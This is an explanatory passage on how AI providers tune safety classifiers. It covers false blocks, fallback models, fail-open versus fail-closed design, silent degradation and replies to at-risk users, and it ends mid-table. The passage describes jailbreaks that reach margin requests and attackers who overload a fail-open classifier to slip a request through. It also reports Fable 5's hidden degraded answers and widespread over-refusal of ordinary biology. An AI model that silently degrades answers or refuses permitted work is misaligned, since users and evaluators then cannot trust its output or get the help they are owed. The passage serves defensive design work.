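These figures alone do not show that the classifier blocks too much. If a false block does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100,000, the classifier prevents 9.5 million units of harm and causes 50,000. The team should still compare it with other settings, as in this invented example for the same 10 million requests. The last three columns give the total harm from false blocks and misses, in millions of units, under different assumptions about how much harm each does.

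| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | False block 1, miss 100,000 | False block 1, miss 1 million | False block 1,000, miss 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Narrow | 80 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 20 | 7 |
| Medium | 95 | 50,000 | 0.55 | 5.1 | 50.5 |
| Broad | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1,000 |

The medium setting is best in the first case and the broad setting in the second. In the third case, where every false block is an emergency, the narrow setting is best and the medium setting is five times worse than having no classifier.

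Nobody can estimate the harm from helping a bioweapon project very precisely, and a tenfold error in C_miss moves the threshold about tenfold. A team can avoid some of this difficulty by starting with the available settings and calculating the tradeoff each one implies. Going from medium to broad blocks another 950,000 legitimate requests to stop four more harmful ones, or 237,500 for each. The people who approve the system can then decide whether they would defend that tradeoff, which may be easier than putting a number on the harm from a catastrophe.

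The base rate also varies by subject. If toxicology accounts for 1 per cent of the 10 million requests but half of the harmful ones, one toxicology request in 2,000 is harmful, fifty times the overall rate. A provider then has good reason to be stricter about toxicology in general, although the rate among hospital staff is probably far lower.

### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers deliberately set to block some requests it considered probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic describes the margin as much larger than in any earlier launch and acknowledges that users would find the false blocks frustrating.

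The margin allows for error, because a classifier sometimes mistakes a harmful request for a borderline one. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests in the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic judged that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June reached only requests in the margin or, at worst, ambiguous ones. A team that sets its threshold by considering requests one at a time would miss this second benefit.

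For computer security, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a company's defences by attacking them, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to known defenders |
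| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from false blocks |

The categories reflect both p and C_miss. Defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as getting past antivirus software, so a request for one may well be legitimate. Anthropic still blocks these requests because of the damage the techniques can do and how often attackers use them. The two dual-use categories differ mainly in how much the answer could add to an attacker's abilities.

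That boundary is hard for a classifier to apply. A request to find flaws is high-risk or low-risk depending on how obscure the flaws are, which may not be clear until the model has found them. Some ordinary bug hunting is therefore likely to be misclassified as high-risk. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers the later Fable 5.1, advises users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks.

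### How often the safeguards fired

According to Anthropic's launch post, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and early data showed no fallback in more than 95 per cent. The post gives no rate per query, and the session figure includes any sessions in which the safeguards correctly stopped harmful requests.

Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, a rewrite of a Fast Company report, attributes a much smaller figure to the company: a fallback rate of about 0.05 per cent of queries. The launch post does not support this figure, which is also the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for a different classifier on an older model, so a hospital should not use it to plan for Fable 5. The two figures could still both be right, because coding agents often send about 100 queries in a session, and a session of that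 length would have a 5 per cent chance of at least one block if blocks were independent.

Neither average shows how the blocking affected scientists. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collected independent testers' results from the launch. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, saw a fallback on roughly 8 per cent of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and security questions. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56 per cent when Vals AI counted them as failures.

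The effect almost disappeared in broader scores. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall Vals Index result from 75.1 to just 74.9 per cent. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would have no reason to expect trouble with biology.

A small anonymous test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how broad the biology block was. It put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects.

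| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school maths | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model, answered all 120 questions. The classifier often blocked questions in the life sciences and chemistry but blocked none in other subjects. The test's author emphasises that it blocked school biology more often than virology, but this finding is less clear, because with 15 questions in each, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test covered one configuration at one moment, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

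Developments Today lists stranger complaints from users, involving RNA data from sheep, résumé editing and the word "cancer", which one user said had triggered the biology safeguard. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported more refusals of harmless requests. These anecdotes cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that some blocks came from classifier errors rather than a deliberate margin, because the rule would not block a greeting under any reasonable weighting of errors.

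Some critics objected to blocking this category at all, as well as to the errors. Anthropic's safeguard on frontier AI development, at first hidden from users, was meant to avoid speeding up other developers whose models might lack adequate protections. Willison welcomed the decision to make it visible but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether. Anthropic admits in the *System Card* that it is uncertain how severe this risk is. The disagreement is therefore largely about C_miss, so a more accurate classifier would not settle it.

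### Biology at the launch and after August

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic gave two reasons for blocking most biology and chemistry requests in Fable 5. It had become more worried about well-resourced groups using its models for dangerous research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. For example, in a test Anthropic described, the underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

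The *System Card* describes a more direct test, in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could make up for missing expertise, though the evidence is weak because there were only three teams of each kind. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its earlier models and very uncertain.

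The threshold rule can stop being useful when the stakes are this high. If a miss does 10 billion times as much harm as a false block, the rule blocks any request with more than one chance in 10 billion of being harmful. No classifier can establish that a biology question is that safe, so the rule blocks the whole subject. A developer who accepts that ratio can permit more only by showing that particular kinds of question add no harm or by finding out who is asking.

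Anthropic took the first route in August. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing the harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent across its products. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology benefited most.

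Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that users had reported sessions stopping mid-task while Anthropic was tuning the safeguards. The update probably helped many of them, but it did much less for professional biologists because virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

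Anthropic has not published the number of biology fallbacks before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how many remain. It has also not said whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one, or how many. It says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

Without the number of misses, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier improved or Anthropic accepted more risk. Suppose the launch version was like the broad setting in the invented table, stopping 99 of 100 harmful requests and blocking a million legitimate ones. An 85 per cent cut would leave 150,000 false blocks. If the new version still stopped 99 harmful requests, false blocks would have fallen with no additional misses. If it stopped only 95, Anthropic would have accepted four more misses to avoid 850,000 false blocks, or one for every 212,500 false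 blocks avoided. That could still be worthwhile. Anthropic attributes the reduction to a classifier that is better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones, which is plausible given the retraining.

Anthropic may have a good reason to withhold exact figures, since an attacker could use them to find the weakest category. It could still share the figures with an independent evaluator, who could check whether misses had risen.

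A reported false-positive rate also depends on how the developer defines a false positive. Anthropic counts one when the classifier flags content outside the scope of its rules. Dual-use toxicology is within that scope, so Anthropic counts blocking a hospital toxicologist as correct, although for the hospital it is a false block. As of September 2026, Anthropic's help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but the classifier could still block a large share of legitimate toxicology.

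### Broad blocking or a later release

Anthropic could have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months instead of blocking most biology. It had been more cautious in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to selected security teams and infrastructure companies while it worked on the safeguards.

For most users, early release with broad blocking is at least as good as waiting. A programmer gets the better model sooner, and a biologist whose question falls back to Opus 4.8 gets the model that would have answered during the delay. The developer also learns from early release which requests the classifiers get wrong. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to find these errors, although this retention policy led one testing organisation to withhold its private questions.

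An early release can still hurt some users. A hospital that moves its assistant to the new model may find that it stops halfway through tasks the older model would have finished. The hospital can avoid this by keeping toxicology tasks on the older model until it has tested the new one. Biologists may also wait longer for full access if the developer feels less pressure to fix the classifiers once most customers are satisfied. For Fable 5, a substantial fix took about two months and did not cover the professionals.

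The main argument for delaying the launch is that attackers cannot jailbreak a model they have no access to. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Delay protects less against theft, because a thief can steal the model whether or not it is on sale. The *System Card* warns that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model.

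Waiting is better when the harm from requests the safeguards miss would outweigh the benefit of early release. As a rough example, suppose users send 10 million requests a week, the new model gives a better answer to 95 per cent of them, and each better answer is worth 0.1 units. Early release then gains 950,000 units a week. If 100 requests a week are harmful and each miss does 100,000 units of harm, early release is worthwhile as long as the safeguards miss no more than nine. If a more capable model raises the harm from each miss to 1 million units, a single miss outweighs the week's benefit. The same safeguards could therefore be good enough for releasing one model but not the next.

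Anthropic's policy has since moved towards delay. In September 2026, its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic was postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). He also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

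The pause on releases is close to the option Anthropic rejected in June, when it chose to release Fable 5 and block most biology. The training delay differs because it affects a model that does not yet exist. Neither step shows that the June decision was wrong, because as models become more capable, the harm from a missed request can grow faster than their classifiers improve. In June, biologists and security specialists gave up most of the new model's benefit so that everyone else could have it, whereas a general pause also makes programmers and office workers wait.

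## What the system should do when a safeguard fires or breaks down

Besides setting the threshold at which a safeguard blocks requests, designers have to choose what the user sees when a request is blocked and what the system does if the safeguard itself stops working. Engineers call a system fail-safe if a failure leaves it in the state that best protects people, and fail-secure if it ends up in the state that best keeps unauthorised people out. These two states can be opposite, as they can for a car's anti-theft device.

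### Porsches that would not start

In late November 2025, Porsche owners in Moscow, Krasnodar and other Russian cities reported that their engines cut out or would not start. Owners and dealers blamed the Vehicle Tracking System (VTS), a factory-fitted anti-theft module that communicates by satellite. The VTS reportedly shuts a car down and disables its fuel system if it loses the satellite signal (CarExpert, 2025).

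A module that works this way is fail-secure. The design makes some sense, because a thief can jam a satellite signal and would easily defeat a tracker that ignored the loss. But the module cannot distinguish jamming from an outage in the satellite service, so an outage also stops the owner.

Most of the evidence comes from owners and from Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, which noticed a surge in service requests from 28 November. In The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars*, a Rolf representative suggests that someone may have caused the failure deliberately, but the newspaper found no evidence of this. Petriv's *Porsche Cars in Russia "Turn Into Bricks" After Massive Satellite Security Outage* attributes the figure of hundreds of cars to a Telegram channel.

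English-language reports differ even on what Rolf said. Paganini (2025), in *Porsche outage in Russia serves as a reminder of the risks*, quotes Rolf's service director as saying that there was "no connection" for all models and engine types, which sounds like a total loss of the satellite link. Red Hot Cyber's *Porsche Russia Alarm Issues Spark Widespread Vehicle Immobilization* (2025) translates the same remark as meaning that the failures did not correlate with model or engine type.

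| Claim | Basis | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many owners suddenly could not drive | Rolf's service requests and owners in several cities | Good; the official importer also reportedly acknowledged a problem |
| The VTS was involved | Some cars started after owners disabled or reset it | Fairly good |
| A lost satellite link triggered the shutdowns | Rolf and press reports | Plausible, but Rolf was still looking for the cause |
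| Hundreds of cars stopped | A Telegram channel | Weak, with no published count |
| Someone did it deliberately | A suggestion by a Rolf representative | None |

A faulty update or a deliberate command could have caused the same symptoms as a lost signal. Porsche's offices in Russia and Germany had not explained the failure when these reports appeared in early December.

A less drastic module could warn the driver when it loses the signal, let the car keep running, and refuse a new start only after two days. A thief with a jammer would also have two days, so the owner would accept a higher risk of theft in exchange for a car that keeps working through a short outage. A hospital assistant that confirms each clinician's identity with a remote service involves the same tradeoff. If the service goes down, the assistant could accept a clinician's successful check from the previous day for one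 more day, but it might then admit someone whose access the hospital has just withdrawn.

### Electronic doors without power

A car door can trap people even without an anti-theft measure. A shut door helps keep occupants in place during a crash, but if an electronic latch loses power, the door may stay shut afterward and endanger them unless someone finds a mechanical release.

In September 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating the 2021 Tesla Model Y. NHTSA's *Electronic door handles become inoperative* (2025) describes nine reports from owners who could not open a door, most commonly parents with a child in the back seat. Four of them broke a window. The handles appeared to fail when the car's low-voltage battery was weak, but no owner reported seeing a warning first. The car had manual releases only on the inside,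 and a small child might not be able to use them. To restore power from outside, a parent would have had to connect another 12-volt source to two points on the car.

In its most recent decision on the subject, in July 2026, NHTSA turned down a request to investigate the 2022 Model 3 for a defect. NHTSA's *Emergency egress controls are not readily accessible and clearly identifiable* (2026) accepts that a hidden release could trap people after a crash or fire and lead to severe injury or death. On this model, only the front doors have a mechanical lever. But NHTSA found only one relevant complaint among about 179,000 cars, and its existing standard does not cover where a release should be or how to label it. It decided that a new rule would be a better remedy and agreed to begin work on one.

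That work may take years and may not produce a rule, according to Scientific American's *Tesla’s electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*. The article also cites Bloomberg's count of at least 15 deaths in crashes where a Tesla's doors would not open. Some of those people might have died even with working doors, but the count suggests that one complaint about one model year is a poor measure of the danger.

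China has gone further with a national standard that will require a mechanical release inside and outside every door except the tailgate from January 2027 (Li, 2026, *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*). Newly approved models must comply fully by January 2028 and already approved models by January 2029. In August 2026, Tesla and other carmakers announced a recall of about 4.3 million cars in China because their doors might be hard to open in an emergency. Tesla accounted for about 2.98 million of them, according to eWeek's *Tesla, Rivals Recall 4.3M Cars in China* (2026). A United Nations commission is drafting similar rules for doors that have lost power (Eckert and Colias, *What we know about the door handles*).

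The Chinese standard requires a backup that works without electricity and that a rescuer can reach from outside. A hospital could apply the same test to the backup for its assistant. A new doctor at night would get little help from a link to an online poisons reference if the network is down, or from a reference book in a locked office. The telephone number of a poisons centre, on the screen and on the wall, would pass the test.

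### Five responses to a block

When a safeguard on an AI system fires, the system can refuse, answer in part, pause, fall back visibly to a weaker model, or silently give a worse answer. Each response affects users and attackers differently.

| Response | Availability | Correctness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no answer | No wrong answer, provided the refusal is clear | The attacker gets nothing but learns that the wording failed |
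| Answer in part | The user gets some help at once | Good if the answer states what it leaves out | The attacker gets only the harmless part, if the system separates it correctly |
| Pause for the user | The user has to be there to edit the request or choose another model | The user knows that the task is unfinished | The attacker can edit the request too |
| Fall back visibly | The user usually gets an answer | The answer may be worse, but the user knows why | The attacker gets whatever help the weaker model gives |
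| Degrade silently | The user always appears to get an answer | The user cannot tell a weakened answer from the model's best | The attacker gets less help and less feedback |

A partial answer can serve the toxicologist well if the designers plan what to leave out. The assistant could explain how to treat the overdose, omit the lethal dose, and refer the toxicologist to the poisons centre for that figure. An answer interrupted halfway through instead loses whatever would have come next. Even when the omission is planned, the assistant should say that it has left something out, since a clinician might otherwise think the answer is complete.

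Pausing is useful only if someone is there to respond. A doctor at a keyboard can reword a question in a few seconds, but an agent that starts sorting case reports at 10 p.m. and pauses at 10:05 may do nothing until the morning shift arrives.

Anthropic uses three of the five responses, depending on the subject and the model. The table shows what happens in its apps when a classifier flags a request to one of two recent models.

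| Subject of the request | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive computer security | May fall back to Opus 4.8 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Does not fall back | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Frontier AI development | Does not fall back | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Refuses outright | Refuses outright |

Anthropic considers Opus 5 too weak at long research projects to need the stricter biology classifier, so Opus 5 can serve as the fallback for Opus 5.5. A toxicologist whose question is rerouted to Opus 5 therefore gets an answer from a recent model, though Opus 5 has safeguards of its own. Falling back would do less to prevent the theft of internal reasoning, because a competitor could probably learn from the weaker model's reasoning too.

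Users can turn off automatic switching. A request that would have triggered a switch then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model. If automatic switching is on, the conversation stays with the weaker model after a switch until the user changes it back. Users can easily overlook this after a long exchange, even though every answer has a label.

### Setting up a fallback in an application

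Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two main ways for businesses that build on Claude's API to set up a fallback. They can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each kind of block, or name up to three models to try in order. Anthropic may change its choices, and it does not publish them for each model. A hospital that has tested its toxicology questions on one fallback model should therefore name that model, then test again before replacing it.

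This fallback covers blocks but not outages. If the main model is overloaded or down, the interface returns an error and does not try another model. In the hospital's fault tree, the fallback covered both. With the same invented figures, about 30 requests in every 10,000 would go unanswered if the fallback covered only blocks, compared with 21 if it covered both. The software supplier can cover outages by writing its own retry.

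The fallback model also needs spare capacity. If it is overloaded, or the customer has reached its usage limit for that model, the interface returns the original refusal. Suppose a hospital group sends 6,000 requests an hour and its limit for the fallback model is 300 an hour. Normally 2 per cent of requests fall back, and the limit covers all 120. If the provider tightens the classifier after an attack and blocks rise to 10 per cent, 600 requests need the fallback and at least 300 of them fail. The load could be higher, because after a fallback the interface may send the rest of the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour.

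If an application shows text while the model is still writing and the classifier interrupts, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen. The clinician then reads an answer written by two models, with a marker in the data where the second takes over. If the application waits for the whole answer instead, the interface discards the partial text and the fallback model starts again. Waiting suits the hospital better because it had already decided to show only answers that the classifier had checked in full.

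Agents can lose the fallback without anyone noticing. The fallback setting does not carry over to requests that an agent's tools make on their own, or to helper agents that the agent starts. A program that retries a failed request may also omit the setting. Anthropic warns that this removes the fallback from the requests most likely to need it.

### How a failed task can look finished

When a request to Claude is blocked, the response still has a success status code, and only the stop reason, "refusal", shows the block. Software that checks only the status code will therefore treat the request as finished.

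The risk is greater in batch processing, where a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. Anthropic marks a refused item in a batch as "succeeded" and records the refusal separately. Its automatic fallback does not work for batches. If a hospital submits 1,000 case reports overnight for summaries and the classifier blocks 40, a program that counts successes would report 1,000 summaries, although only 960 exist.

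A blank summary looks wrong to anyone who opens it, but the failure can be harder to spot when an empty answer is also a valid one. For example, a program might ask the model to list dangerous interactions between a patient's medicines and show "none found" if the list is empty. If a safeguard blocked the model's response, the doctor would see "none found" for a combination that the model never checked.

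Monitoring can miss these failures too, because operators usually set alarms for a rise in error codes, and a refusal does not produce an error code. An application should read the stop reason before it uses the answer, and record whether the request was answered, answered by the fallback, or not answered. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also advises developers to write a clear message for users, which would replace the empty box.

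Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and setting an alarm on the gap between them. That gap can hide unanswered requests, because later questions in a conversation can go straight to the fallback model without a new refusal. For example, if 40 requests are refused and the fallback model answers 30 of them, ten go unanswered. If the fallback model then answers ten later questions in the same conversations, both counts are 40 and the gap disappears. It is safer to count the requests whose final result is a refusal.

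When a safeguard returns an error code for a blocked prompt, ordinary monitoring detects it, but the application may mistake the block for a technical fault. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses, has returned an error, status 400, when its filter blocks a prompt. When users of a vaccine information assistant on Azure asked whether a rumour about autism was true, the filter blocked the question and the application unexpectedly switched to its procedure for failures.

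### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work were a case of silent degradation. Requests about biology and computer security instead fell back to another model with a visible notice. Researchers could learn from the model's technical document that the limits on AI development work existed, but not whether they affected a particular answer.

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up the developers who were most willing to break its terms of use. After the criticism began, Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because attackers cannot easily probe a limit they cannot see, which allowed it to make the limits narrower (statement in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

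Secrecy would probably have slowed determined attackers without stopping them. After reading the document, an AI company could have sent the same question to Fable 5 and a rival model and compared the answers. An ordinary user who suspected nothing would have had no reason to do this.

Critics objected within hours. Goldman reports that they felt a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, complained that Anthropic had underhandedly taken away access to a leading model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

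Hidden limits also make a model hard to evaluate. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but the effect would have been much greater among people who work on AI infrastructure. If their questions made up 1 per cent of traffic and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would affect 3 per cent of their questions. If the model normally got 10 per cent of such questions wrong and 80 per cent of weakened answers were wrong, an evaluator would measure an error rate of about 12.1 per cent. About one in five of the errors would come from the safeguard, but the evaluator could not tell which ones. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the idea was bad, the model was weak or the safeguard had fired.

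Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and businesses using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false blocks while the company refined the classifiers.

A safeguard that tells users when it fires seems better than a hidden one, even if it is less accurate. If making it visible tripled the number of users affected, from three to nine in every 10,000, the nine would get an answer labelled as coming from a weaker model and could seek help elsewhere. With the hidden safeguard, the three would get a bad answer without knowing it. Visibility would also let the other 9,991 trust that a poor answer was the model's own mistake and not the effect of a safeguard.

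The change did not satisfy everyone, because some critics objected to the limits themselves. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while holding others back, which would increase the imbalance of power. A visible notice does not address that concern. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that restricting AI work would slow research on diseases such as cancer.

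Developers can tell users that a safeguard has fired without explaining exactly what triggered it. Anthropic's interface, for instance, usually gives a broad category such as "bio" or "cyber". That is enough for a user to rephrase the question, try another source or appeal. An attacker also learns something from the category, but not which phrase to change.

### When the safeguard itself breaks down

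A classifier can crash, lose its network connection or take too long. A fail-open system then lets requests through unchecked, while a fail-closed system blocks them all. An application needs a rule for this before it happens, because otherwise a request waiting for a check will wait until some other part of the system times out.

If a classifier is down while 100,000 requests arrive, one of them harmful, failing open lets the harmful request through and failing closed blocks the 99,999 legitimate ones. As in the earlier examples, a false block does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100,000. Failing open therefore does 100,000 units of harm and failing closed does 99,999, so small changes in the circumstances determine which option does less harm.

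| Circumstances | Harm from failing open | Harm from failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Ten attackers send requests during the breakdown | 1 million | 100,000 |
| A miss does 1 million units of harm | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Every false block is an emergency that does 1,000 units of harm | 100,000 | 100 million |

There may well be more attackers than usual during a breakdown. An attacker who knows that the system fails open can flood the classifier with long documents until it times out, then send a request it would have blocked. Failing closed prevents this attack, but it lets anyone who overloads the classifier cut off every legitimate user. The hospital should therefore keep its own requests separate from public traffic, so that a flood elsewhere does not use up its share of the classifier's capacity.

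Azure OpenAI has used a fail-open filter. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as of 2024, if the filter was down or could not finish in time, the request went ahead without it and the response included an error message about the filter. This keeps customers' applications running, but a customer who never looks for the message cannot know which answers went unchecked.

*GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a forum post from January 2024, describes a confusing reply to a developer's script that had worked the day before. The reply contained no text, yet its stop reason was "stop", the normal reason for an answer to end. It also included a filter error stating that the contents were not filtered, and it recorded 1,192 tokens of generated text that the developer could not see. The post does not establish whether the filter error caused the empty reply, but a program that checked only the stop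 reason would have missed both the error and the missing text.

Microsoft advises customers to test the filter in their own applications. Those tests should cover cases where the filter is slow or missing, which the software supplier can simulate by replacing the filter's results with an error. Microsoft also monitors the service for signs of misuse, separately from the filter. This kind of monitoring limits the damage from failing open, because staff can run the missed checks later.

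When the main classifier fails, a system has options between checking nothing and blocking everything. It could use a simpler check, such as the word matching in *Aletheia*, or send all requests to a weaker model that needs less protection. It could also block only requests about dangerous subjects, provided that it can still identify the subject without the classifier. Non-urgent requests can wait in a queue until the classifier works again.

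These alternatives need time to run. The hospital's assistant has 30 seconds to give an answer or a clear notice that there is none. If the main model takes 12 seconds to answer and the application waits up to 8 seconds for the check, 10 seconds remain for the weaker model. Waiting 20 seconds for a check that normally takes 5 would leave no time for anything else. The backup also must not depend on the classifier that just failed, because the same failure would disable it too.

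### Choosing defaults

The defaults below depend on the severity of misuse and the harm from denying a legitimate request. Severity means the harm that an answer could add to what other tools already allow. A system may need several rows. For example, a hospital assistant handles both appointment letters and questions about poisons. None of the rows uses silent degradation, and every block comes with a notice. Where both kinds of harm are high, the default includes a route to a person or a reference that works without the AI system. This route also helps if the provider withdraws the model, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 for all users.

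| Severity of misuse | Harm from denial | When the safeguard fires | When the safeguard breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as spam | Low, such as a late essay | Pause and let the user edit the request | Fail open and check the logs later |
| Minor, such as a dose printed in any textbook | High, such as delayed treatment | Give the useful part at once and state what is missing | Fail open, mark the answer as unchecked and review it later |
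| Serious, such as a poisoning or a break-in at a company | Low, such as a student's delayed coursework | Fall back visibly or refuse | Fail closed and put the request in a queue |
| Serious, such as a poisoning | High, such as a toxicologist with a patient waiting | Fall back visibly to a tested model, and show the poisons centre's number | Use a weaker model with a simpler check, and show the poisons centre's number |
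| Catastrophic, such as an engineered virus | Low, such as a question asked out of curiosity | Refuse | Fail closed |
| Catastrophic, such as an engineered virus | High, such as vaccine work during an outbreak | Refuse, and refer the user to staff who can verify the request | Fail closed, and have staff handle urgent requests |

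## How to protect users who are themselves at risk

When an AI system refuses to answer a question from someone in danger, that person remains in danger while looking for help elsewhere. Some people stop looking. In about half of the sets of conversations Kireyev studied, users were less likely to write again after a refusal. Giving up on the chatbot matters more for someone who has mentioned suicide only to it, and who may not tell anyone else, than for a student who can open a textbook instead.

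Both a dangerous answer and a refusal can hurt a suicidal user, so the designer has to find the safest reply for that person instead of weighing users against third parties. That reply is often a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail.

### Three requests that resemble misuse

| Request | Harm from a full answer | Harm from a bare refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous, because a relative may have taken too much | A poisoner or a suicidal person learns the amount, and a number may falsely reassure the family | The family loses time while the drug takes effect |
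| A suicidal user asks about methods | An attempt becomes more likely to kill | The person stops talking, or finds a website that encourages suicide |
| Someone leaving an abusive partner asks how people track phones and cars | A stalker learns to follow someone secretly | The partner follows the person to a new address |

A relative worried about an overdose rarely needs to know the toxic dose, which is what a poisoner would want, because the danger of a given amount depends on the patient's weight and health, other medicines and the time since the overdose. The reply should start with the emergency number and the poisons centre. It should tell the family to call now even if the patient feels well, because an overdose of paracetamol can damage the liver before serious symptoms appear. It can then list what to have ready, such as the packet, the number of missing tablets and the time they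 were taken.

Suppose that of 1,000 people who ask this question, 30 are dealing with an overdose and ten are thinking of taking one. A full answer gives the 30 a number they may misread and endangers the ten, while a bare refusal leaves all 40 without help. Advice to call for help suits all 40, and the response can still tell the other 960 the maximum dose printed on the packet. The hospital toxicologist needs the lethal dose, which is why that case depended on proving who was asking.

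When a user is suicidal, the reply should acknowledge what they have written and decline to describe methods. It should ask whether they are in immediate danger, suggest they put distance between themselves and anything they might use, and offer a helpline or help with contacting someone they trust. The system should then keep the conversation going. Many people ask about methods without mentioning distress, and a novelist might use the same words. The reply can leave out the method and ask whether the person is all right in either case, since neither would inconvenience a novelist much.

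The system can answer the tracking question helpfully while giving a stalker little of use. It can explain how to check who receives the phone's location, which other devices are signed in to its accounts, and whether there is an unfamiliar tracker in the car or a bag. It can leave out how to secretly install or hide a tracker. A stalker would still learn where victims look, so some risk remains.

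The reply also needs to warn that the partner may be reading the phone, so the person should continue on a device the partner has never handled. It should also say that removing a tracker may alert the partner, so it is safer to plan with a domestic violence service first.

Safeguards that contact other people can harm the users they are meant to protect. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that can notify a person the user has chosen when there are signs of serious risk. If that person is an abusive partner, the notification could make the abuse worse. Users should be able to remove a contact without the system telling that person.

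### Safe-completions training

OpenAI developed a training method that rewards this kind of partial answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with the company's earlier refusal training. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed specifications when asked about a circuit for igniting a firework composition from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same request. The model was judging intent from the wording, which an attacker can easily change.

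Safe-completions training judges the output more than the request. In the first stage, the developers show a reasoning model each prompt together with the safety policy and record its reasoning and answer. They then train the new model on the prompt, reasoning and answer without the policy, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. It learns three kinds of reply:

- a full answer to a harmless request
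- a general answer without operational detail, when the policy restricts the subject
- a refusal with a short reason and alternatives, when even a partial answer would be unsafe

In the second stage, the model writes replies and automated graders score each one from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and helpfulness (h). The reward is r = h × s. A reply can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wellbeing and goals in another way. The table applies the formula to the overdose question, using invented scores.

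| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
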